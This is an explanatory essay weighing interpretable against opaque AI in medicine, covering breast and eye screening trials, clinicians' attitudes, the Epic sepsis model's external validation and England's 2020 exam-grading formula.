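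### Images and text

The trade-off is much harder to avoid with images and text. Unlike a blood pressure reading, a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a radiologist would learn nothing from a list of points assigned to each pixel. A useful model has to build its own features out of thousands of pixels, which neural networks do well. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate both fields. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex model has a right answer to find.

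Rudin still thinks image models can be partly interpretable. Her colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the similarities to reach its answer, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A user can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted. But the network computes the similarities through layers that nobody can read, so it is less interpretable than a pneumonia score that a doctor can add up by hand.

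INSEAD Knowledge lists medical image diagnosis and generative tools such as ChatGPT among the applications where a black box may be the only feasible option. Rudin's proposed ban would not apply where no equally accurate interpretable model exists.

### The priest's visit

A strange predictor does not always make a model dangerous, though the asthma story can suggest that it does. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, describes a model for predicting deaths in hospital that relied on facts such as whether a priest had visited the patient. The visit predicts death because priests come when the staff or the family already expect the patient to die. Shah thinks doctors who lose confidence in the model after seeing this would be wrong to stop using it if its purpose is to help them decide when to call the family. For that,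 they only need to know that it was right nine of the last ten times.

The two cases differ in how doctors would use the prediction. Calling the family does not change why a priest's visit predicts death, but sending asthmatic patients home would remove the intensive care that made asthma predict survival. The asthma model would be harmless if a hospital used it only to forecast how many pneumonia patients would die under its current practices, and the priest model would become dangerous if doctors used it to decide whom to stop treating.

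Shah's example shows that an odd predictor is not enough reason to reject a model. It also shows why doctors might want to know the predictors, since they have to judge whether their own decisions will break the pattern.

### Could testing have found the asthma error?

Like the philosopher Alex John London, Shah compares AI models to drugs that nobody fully understands, and he thinks "judicious testing should be enough". He adds that readable models can backfire, citing an experiment in which people who saw how a model calculated apartment prices were more likely to accept its obvious mistakes.

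Ordinary testing would probably have missed the asthma error. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care and mostly survived. The network would have looked accurate even in a separate check on asthmatic patients.

The researchers could have found the asthma problem with a more deliberate test, by switching the asthma entry in each patient's record from yes to no or the reverse and checking whether the predicted risk moved the wrong way. Doing this for all 46 features and all 4,352 test patients would take about 200,000 runs, which a modern computer could easily do. This supports Shen's view that people can learn what they need by running a program freely. A doctor would still have to recognise from the results that asthma should not lower the risk, just as a doctor reading the GA2M would.

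The readable model still has an advantage when a fault involves several features together. A neural network can respond to any combination of features, and 46 features make 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. The GA2M contains only ten pairs and no larger groups, so a doctor can check all of them for such faults. A randomised trial, the standard that Shah cites for drugs, might also have exposed the asthma error, but only after the network had recommended sending asthmatic patients home.

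## AI in medical screening and the case for accuracy first

Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes would exempt many programs that read medical images. Some health services already use such programs, and researchers have tested a few in the kind of trial Shah recommends. Much of the best evidence comes from screening, which means testing many people who feel well in order to catch a disease early.

### An eye test without a specialist

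Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before a person notices a change in their sight. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for this damage in photographs and gives a result without a specialist checking it. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the main trial included 900 people with diabetes. The program identified 87.2 percent of the people who had the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7 percent of those who did not (its specificity). Both figures met targets set before the trial.

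Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 200 have the disease. At these rates, the program would catch about 174 of the 200 and miss 26. It would also send about 74 people without the disease to a specialist, who can correct the false alarms. But nobody looks at the photographs of the 26 people the program wrongly cleared, so the clinic is relying only on the program's record of accuracy.

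Whether 26 missed cases is acceptable depends on the alternative. *Machine learning in medicine* (Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman, 2021) describes a smartphone program that screens for the same disease in regions short of eye care. If the alternative in those regions is no test, all 200 people would go undiagnosed.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with the help of Transpara, a commercial AI program. Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk images, the program's marks on suspicious areas, but not the reasons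 for those marks.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44 percent less reading work. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The trial would count as a success if it could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher with AI than with double reading. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI narrowly met that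 standard.

Because that confidence interval includes 1, the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The news site ecancer overstated the result by reporting that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but Gommers and colleagues present that comparison as descriptive only.

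The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) for the AI group. The total is 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.76 without. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same amount of cancer, so the roughly 1.2 extra cases per 1,000 need explaining. Some may be due to chance. Others may be cancers that AI found years early, which is the purpose of screening, or cancers that would never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. Specificity does not measure overdiagnosis, because a harmless cancer still counts as a correct detection. Sánchez notes that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

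Even so, the program did at least as well as the second radiologist it mostly replaced, on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It belongs with the accurate black boxes on the grid.

### Why screening programmes want it

Saving labour is a large part of AI's appeal in screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German screening programme, describes a shortage of radiologists in screening programmes, where each one reads hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. It also predicts that the workload will grow, because guidelines now recommend screening for younger and older women than before. The MASAI researchers thought their results could justify adoption, particularly where staff are short. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns, however,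 that AI will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

A screening programme short of staff could reasonably buy a tool that halves radiologists' reading workload even if it found no additional cancers. Adoption of such a tool is evidence against the strict view that nobody will accept an opaque system, but it is weaker evidence of trust, because a radiologist still reads every image in an arrangement like MASAI's.

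### What ECG readers asked for

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and many ECG machines also print a computer's interpretation. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 British clinicians who use ECGs. Most distrusted the printed interpretations. One called them "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned during their training to ignore them. A junior doctor described being terrified when a computer's interpretation indicated a major heart attack that the doctor could not see in the tracing.

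These interviews complicate Shen's example of doctors who trust ECG machines because the machines have proved reliable. Doctors can trust the tracing and still ignore the diagnosis printed above it, so hospitals have adopted software that many of their doctors do not rely on.

When the researchers asked about future AI, most of the clinicians did not particularly want to understand how it reached its decisions, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. An emergency doctor who already felt overwhelmed with information said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less". A few wanted explanations, for example to learn an algorithm's weaknesses or to reassure patients that their doctors understood the machines.

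The researchers were developing an explainable ECG program, so they had little reason to look for this indifference. They showed the clinicians tracings their program had coloured to show an abnormality. The clinicians liked the colours but seemed to care much less that explainable rules had produced them. One said that highlighting "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws", which is a little worrying, because a program can highlight part of a tracing and still be wrong.

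The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through mailing lists and word of mouth. The question was also easier than the one a hospital faces, since no manufacturer can guarantee accuracy. But the clinicians complained mainly about the existing software's mistakes, as we would expect if the accuracy view is right.

### The argument for accuracy

London set out the best-known version of the accuracy-first argument in 2019, starting with gaps in medical knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century and are still uncertain why it works. London thinks they were right to use both drugs because there was good evidence that the drugs helped.

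The case for accuracy first also rests on the claim that explanations have a poor record in medicine. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, London argues that the results of rigorous testing are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. A plausible account of how a program works would therefore be weak evidence that it works.

London then notes that a less accurate test misses diseases that a better test would have found, or sends healthy people for unnecessary procedures. Anyone who chooses a less accurate model because it is simpler accepts those harms on the patients' behalf. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" without assurance that some other benefit makes up for the harms.

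Because of that condition, critics can accept most of the argument and still reject the conclusion for a particular system by showing that interpretability brings patients a benefit large enough to outweigh the lost accuracy. MASAI does not settle this, because it compared an opaque program with radiologists and not with an interpretable program. It supports using the opaque program in place of a second reader, but it can't show how much less accurate an interpretable program would have been.

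London's argument is mainly about which systems hospitals should choose. In 2021 the philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma asked what justifies a doctor in believing an opaque system's output. Their answer, called computational reliabilism, is that the output must come from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. On this view, an oncologist can be justified in trusting a program's recommended chemotherapy dose without knowing how the program calculated it.

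Reliability in this sense requires a good test score, but it also depends on how people designed, coded and maintained the system, and on what experts know about the subject. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if the program did well on a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

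This makes the theory more plausible, but it also brings back some need to look inside the program. An expert can reject the face program without examining how it works, because a face is all it has to go on. A chest X-ray is a sensible basis for a diagnosis, but the program may use the wrong part of it. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes programs that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Researchers who investigated them found that many relied on features such as text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

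### Do doctors meet the same standard?

Defenders of opaque AI often add that its critics apply a double standard, because doctors cannot fully explain their own decisions either. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are often wrong about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards without realising it. One of the ECG interviewees said that a doctor with enough experience of reading tracings has "a bit of instinct and gut to rely on". If a hospital accepts instinct from a cardiologist, it seems unfair to demand a fuller explanation from a program with a better record.

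Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, find this persuasive as an argument against banning opaque AI altogether. But they point out that it leaves open whether an interpretable system would be better still, since doctors being partly opaque doesn't make their opacity a good thing.

Buijsman replies more directly that a doctor's stated reasons are useful even when they don't perfectly record the doctor's thinking. If a radiologist says that a cluster of white specks looks malignant, a colleague can look at the specks and disagree, with little need to know what went on in the radiologist's brain. Hatherley and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, and a justification, which gives reasons to think the judgement is good.

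The reply works, but it changes what critics should ask of AI. If doctors mainly owe each other reasons a colleague can check, a program could meet the same standard by giving checkable reasons, even if they did not reflect its calculations. A developer trying to find out whether the program relies on shoulder positions would still need an explanation that accurately describes those calculations.

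Other critics dispute the comparison with drugs. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, note that medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only trained specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that someone has to control. They also think that not knowing how a drug works is often a problem to solve, which makes it a poor precedent for AI.

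Blackman and Veerapen quote another critic, who says that a doctor prescribing lithium at least knows the factors behind the prescription and can decide against the drug if the trials included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. They answer that a doctor can make the same check on a black box by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. That seems right, provided the developer publishes who those people were.

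### From the output to the patient

The most practical objection to London is that an accurate program benefits patients only if someone acts sensibly on its output. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results. People are especially prone to this aversion when they are experts in the task, have seen the program make a mistake, or find the program opaque.

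Suppose a black box flags 90 of every 100 cancers and doctors act on 80 percent of its alarms. An interpretable program flags only 85, but doctors act on 95 percent of its alarms. The black box then leads to treatment for 72 patients and the interpretable program for about 81. These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on whether doctors follow interpretable programs that much more often. If they do, preferring accuracy could lead to more deaths, as Hatherley and colleagues suggest.

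Buijsman collects experiments in which accurate advice failed to help. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and could revise their answers after seeing the verdict of an AI that was right 86 percent of the time. They scored 53.9 percent, slightly worse than the 55.5 percent scored by people without the AI, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85 percent accurate AI did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. So people may ignore a good system or rely on it too much, and its accuracy alone doesn't predict which.

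This objection largely does not apply to MASAI, because the trial tested radiologists and the program together. Its results already include the effects of any good advice the radiologists ignored or bad advice they followed. Hatherley and colleagues wrote before those results came out, when they could point to a lack of evidence that even very accurate medical AI helped patients. Buijsman accepts that there is no results-based objection to an opaque system that leads to better results in practice.

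Buijsman also objects that a patient who wants to challenge a decision needs to know the reasons for it, as do the people who have to prevent the next mistake. The proposed solution is to limit the role of opaque AI in final decisions. In another Swedish breast screening study, one radiologist and one AI program read each mammogram independently, and either could send the woman for further tests. Similarly, a health insurer uses AI to approve straightforward claims automatically, while an employee assesses the rest without AI help and can explain any refusal.

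MASAI's radiologists could see the AI's scores, so the trial did not keep that distance, but it still did well. The retinal test fits the proposal only partly. In the insurance scheme, the AI acts alone only when it approves a request, and a person handles every refusal. With the retinal test, a specialist examines the people the AI flags, but those it wrongly clears may go without treatment and have no decision-maker to question.

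A trial can also miss effects that take time to appear. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which a program helped doctors find growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, rose from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. But in a separate study, doctors' detection rate when working without AI fell from 28.4 percent before AI became routine to 22.4 percent afterward. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that comes to depend on such a program will have less skilled doctors when the program fails.

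Cinà and colleagues think choosing between trials and explanations is a false dilemma. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation could help developers discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. Clinicians could also use explanations to notice faults in a running system. The case for explanations is stronger for programs that use medical records than for those that read screening images. A doctor can judge whether a patient's glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction. But Cinà and colleagues admit that when a program highlights a kidney on a scan, the doctor cannot tell whether it recognised the kidney or reacted to something else in the same place.

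### Whether a trial in Sweden is enough for England

The MASAI trial tested one program on Swedish women with a median age of about 54. Grote argues that results from trials like this carry over to new places less reliably than the results of drug trials. A hospital may use different cameras, label its data differently or treat different kinds of patient, and any of these can make a neural network perform worse. In Thailand, for example, poor lighting hampered the eye-disease model.

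A test of Google's mammography AI in England's National Health Service (NHS) shows how this can happen on a smaller scale. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers first ran the program on 115,973 past mammograms. It detected 54.1 percent of the cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist, but its specificity was slightly lower. (Both detection rates are far below MASAI's, partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, so more cancers had time to appear.) They then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect care. The data had shifted enough that they had to reset the program's threshold.

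A shift like this can be dangerous even if the program still ranks patients as well as before. For example, a threshold might be set to flag the highest-scoring 10 percent of mammograms. If a new scanner lowers every score slightly, the program may flag only 5 percent and miss some cancers, with no change in its AUC.

The researchers found the problem by running the program on current patients, and they could correct it without understanding the network. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places, although he thinks it helps. Yoon and colleagues give a well-known example of how it can help, in which a program seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves but was detecting snow in the background of the wolf photographs. More tests on similar photographs would have confirmed its accuracy, and someone would have had to think of testing it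 on photographs of wolves on grass to expose the problem.

Unlike a drug, software can also change after a trial. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the figures were almost identical, at 45.0 and 44.5 percent. A clinic that buys the newer version can reasonably infer that it will do at least as well as the one in the trial, but MASAI did not test this.

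In November 2026, ten months after the final Swedish results, researchers in England began their own £10 million trial, called EDITH. It will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the NHS will change its screening only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the present method. The reported conditions do not include an explanation of how the AI reads a mammogram.

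## A hospital sepsis alert and England's 2020 exam grades

England's breast screening programme is waiting for a trial before it changes how it reads mammograms, but hundreds of American hospitals turned on a program that predicts sepsis before outsiders had properly tested it. The program's method was secret, and many hospitals kept using it after a large test found that it missed most cases. England's exam regulator published the whole method it had used to calculate pupils' grades in 2020. That method also made many mistakes, and the regulator had to abandon it four days after publishing it.

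### A warning built into the records software

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if doctors treat it early. Tech Brew (2021) cites a US government figure that one in three patients who die in hospital have sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, recalculates it every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

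*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version of Epic's model as a penalized logistic regression, which includes a penalty that keeps the weights small. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s had preferred logistic regression because they could read it. Epic's model was opaque mainly because it was a trade secret, so publishing the weights would have removed most of the opacity.

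In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert. These are the results, with the missing cells filled in by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
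| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. It classified about 80 percent of the stays correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would have classified 93 percent correctly. Tech Brew confused AUC with accuracy when it reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time".

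The most damaging finding is probably that the model caught only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it caught. A ward would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such late-treated patient.

### An alarm that followed the doctors

Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of when sepsis begins but was not wrong. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to help hospitals or patients.

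The timing matters because the original model used antibiotics as a predictor. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score, and the doctor then learns nothing new from the alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes a later study in which the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases. The figure fell to 63 percent when the researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned the clinicians' suspicion rather than the patients' physiology.

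An order for antibiotics reflects what the staff already believe, as the priest's visit does in Nigam Shah's example. But a sepsis alert is only useful if it comes before the doctor suspects sepsis.

A doctor who saw antibiotics in a published list of weights might well have spotted the problem, which favours Rudin's position. The Michigan test required only the model's scores and the patients' outcomes. That fits Shen's view that people can judge a program by running it, but the evidence came after hundreds of hospitals had installed the program.

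Epic objected that the study's researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently, and had ignored two published studies of the model's performance, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. The complaint about calibration is only partly convincing. Refitting the weights to Michigan's patients might have raised the AUC, but choosing a better threshold would have changed only the number of alerts.

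Results did vary widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is respectable. When researchers compared nine hospitals, the model did worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two county emergency departments the model caught 14.7 percent of cases within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes. So Epic was right that one hospital's result is not enough to establish how the model will do elsewhere, but that is also a reason for every hospital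 to test it before using it.

### Why so many hospitals had it

MYCIN required doctors to find a terminal and type in laboratory results that were already on another computer. Epic's model ran inside the records system that the hospital had already bought and took its data from there, so nobody had to type anything.

This convenience seems to matter nationally. ASTP/ONC, the US government office for health technology, found that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI built into their records system in 2024. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports from the same data that 80 percent of hospitals used models from their records supplier. Adoption was 90 percent among customers of the leading supplier and 50 percent among other hospitals.

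The gap between suppliers may have other causes. Hospitals in a larger group are more likely to use AI (86 percent, against 37 percent of independent hospitals) and may buy different software. Medical guidelines also strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, so a hospital that wasn't using a screening tool had a reason to turn on whichever one it already had.

In a 2023 survey, only 61 percent of the hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, MedTech Dive reports.

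TREWS, another sepsis warning system, had better evidence behind it than Epic's model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it with nurses and intensive care doctors. Mirugwe reports that a 2022 study at several hospitals linked TREWS to fewer sepsis deaths and faster antibiotics. Epic's model still remained in hundreds of hospitals after the study appeared. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* makes the same point in its title.

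### What Epic and the hospitals did next

Some hospitals had already acted because of false alarms before the Michigan results came out. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts when nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) supported the nurses' complaint. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent between three weeks before the first Covid-19 case and three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43 percent even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients.

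STAT reports that elsewhere doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the alerts in 2023. The model was in routine use, but many of its users did not rely on it, much as British clinicians had learned to ignore printed ECG interpretations.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. It released this second version in 2022, with a definition of sepsis that matched the international consensus. The model is a set of boosted decision trees, which people can't read the way they could read a list of weights. Hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients.

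Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For the last two rows of the table, they set each version's threshold so it caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | logistic regression | boosted decision trees |
| AUC at the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 60% | 60% |
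| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was more accurate at every site. Epic had replaced a readable type of model with an unreadable one, but it had also changed the definition of sepsis and allowed local tuning, so the comparison cannot show that the extra complexity caused the improvement.

With the new version, staff still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will develop in the next 12 hours. The alert threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or be overwhelmed by alerts. The study's design made it impossible to tell whether the alerts save lives.

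By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. All four health systems in the 2026 study used the original for live alerts until they switched. The University of Michigan had gone back to the original, and its data on the new version begin in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their findings.

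Hospitals adopted the original sepsis model even though it was opaque and error-prone, which counts against both the view that trust depends on interpretability and the view that it depends on accuracy. The case is weaker evidence about what clinicians trust, because managers generally choose a hospital's software and ward staff ignored many of the alerts.

### How the exam formula worked

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19, including A levels, which pupils in England take at 18 and universities use to decide whom to admit. Schools instead had to submit the grade they believed each pupil would have achieved (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021, *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*). They also had to rank their pupils in each subject.

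The exam regulator, Ofqual, thought the teachers' grades were too generous. In Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, it calculated that they would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent in one year. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. The government had asked for results similar to those of earlier years, so Ofqual used a formula to bring them down:

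P = c + r(q − p)

The formula works on one school, one subject and one grade at a time. P is the share of this year's pupils who should get that grade or better, and c is the share who did so at the same school in recent years. The term q − p adjusts for this year's pupils being stronger or weaker than earlier ones. Ofqual predicted the share for the earlier pupils (p) and for this year's (q) from their GCSE results (exams taken at 16) and the national relationship between GCSEs and A levels. In its example subject, 78.6 percent of pupils in the top tenth at GCSE had gone on to get an A or better, compared with 6.7 percent of those in the fifth tenth. The term r reduces the adjustment if some pupils have no GCSE results on record.

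Take an invented history class of 20 pupils, slightly stronger than their predecessors, with r at 0.8:

| Grade or better | c | p | q | P | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 1 |
| A | 20% | 22% | 27% | 24% | 5 |
| B | 50% | 48% | 58% | 58% | 12 |
| C | 80% | 76% | 81% | 84% | 17 |
| D | 95% | 92% | 92% | 95% | 19 |
| E | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 20 |

For grade B or above, the formula gives 50 + 0.8 × (58 − 48) = 58 percent, which rounds to 12 pupils. Pupils then receive grades in the order their teachers ranked them. The top pupil gets the A*, the next four get As, the next seven get Bs, and so on down to the last, who gets an E.

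If the teachers had proposed one A*, six As, eight Bs and five Cs, eight of the 20 pupils would get lower grades than proposed. The pupil ranked last would drop from a C to an E because one in twenty of the school's earlier pupils got an E. That pupil's work would affect the result only through the teachers' ranking. Unlike the AI grading programs that schools and universities have since tried, the formula did not take pupils' work as input.

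The exam boards then moved the grade boundaries slightly to reach the planned national totals, changing the grades of the pupils closest to a boundary first.

Ofqual did not apply the formula fully to small classes, because no statistical model can reliably predict the results of a handful of pupils. Where a school had few entries in a subject, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' generous grades. Latin classes are usually very small, and the share of Latin pupils who got an A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than predicted from their GCSEs, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at independent schools, which charge fees, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Small classes probably explain part of that gap. Ofqual found no evidence that its process had introduced bias against any social group.

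### How often it was wrong

Ofqual tested the method by using it to predict the 2019 results, which it already knew.

| A-level subject | Exactly right | Right to within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| History | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| French | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| Italian | 26.7% | 75.0% |

So even in history, its best subject, the method gave about one pupil in three the wrong grade. Ofqual pointed out that ordinary exams are unreliable too, and that its accuracy figures were similar to the chance that an examiner and a senior examiner would give the same grade. But the test assumed that every school had ranked its pupils correctly, and in 2020 teachers were bound to get some rankings wrong, so the real error rate was probably higher.

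Ofqual compared its method with several others. One of them matched more grades in all eight subjects in the comparison, but never by more than 1.7 percentage points. Ofqual also considered how the methods affected different groups of pupils, how easily exam boards could run them, and how easily it could explain them to schools. It may therefore have chosen a very slightly less accurate method partly because people could understand it.

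### Four days in August

Ofqual published its method on 13 August 2020, the day pupils received their A-level results. Of 718,276 grades, 39.1 percent were lower than teachers had proposed and 2.2 percent were higher. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, but 3.3 percent of all grades fell by two and 0.2 percent by three or more. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4 percent of grades were within one grade of the teachers' proposals, but that figure includes any pupil who needed an A and got a B.

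Pupils protested, and on 17 August the authorities decided to award the teachers' grades. A notice added later to Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) confirms the date. Pupils whose calculated grade was higher kept it, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

The exam formula was open and error-prone, and people rejected it. That fits both the case for openness and the case for accuracy, so we cannot use it to choose between them. Accuracy may not even have improved when the formula was dropped. Nobody sat the exams, so nobody can count how many of the formula's or the teachers' grades were wrong, and the teachers' grades were almost certainly too high on average.

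### Who could see the mistakes

A pupil who had applied to university could compare the calculated grade with the grade a teacher had predicted for the application. When the two differed, the formula may sometimes have been right. But each difference affected an identifiable pupil, who could lose a university place because of it, and hundreds of thousands of these differences appeared on the same morning.

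When the model misses a case of sepsis, the error is much harder to notice because no alert appears. The patient gets worse, a doctor eventually recognises sepsis, and nobody on the ward has any particular reason to look up the model's earlier score. The family would rarely know that the model existed. Researchers had to use the records of 38,455 hospital stays to count the misses.

False alarms are easy to notice because a nurse has to deal with each one. Michigan paused the model over false alarms in 2020, before anyone had published its rate of missed cases. The model and its degree of secrecy were the same for both kinds of error, so this is better evidence that visible errors matter than a comparison between a hospital and an exam board.

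The two systems also differed in other ways. The exam formula decided grades, while the sepsis model only advised doctors, who could overrule it. Ministers could replace all the calculated grades at once with teachers' grades that the exam boards already held. Hundreds of hospitals would each have to decide separately whether to turn off their sepsis alerts, and any that did would need another way to screen patients. Any of these differences could have contributed to the outcome.

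Making errors visible was not enough either. After June 2021, any hospital manager could read that the sepsis model had missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan, but most of the people who learned of the errors were not harmed by them, and more than 100 organisations were still using the model four years later.

### Did openness expose the exam formula?

Defenders of openness can argue instead that Ofqual's publication worked as it should, because it let the public find a bad system's faults and get rid of the system, while Epic's secrecy protected a bad system for years.

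This reading doesn't fit the timing well, because the method and the grades came out on the same day. Pupils didn't need the formula to see that they had received a lower grade, such as a B instead of an A. If Ofqual had kept the formula secret, they would have had the same grades to complain about, and perhaps a stronger complaint.

But the published method let critics see that a school's past results could limit the grades its current pupils received, and that small classes escaped much of the adjustment. Critics could then explain why the rule was unfair to a strong pupil at a historically weak school, which a pupil could not do from one disappointing grade. Ofqual also published the number of grades it had lowered, so nobody had to estimate the total from individual complaints.

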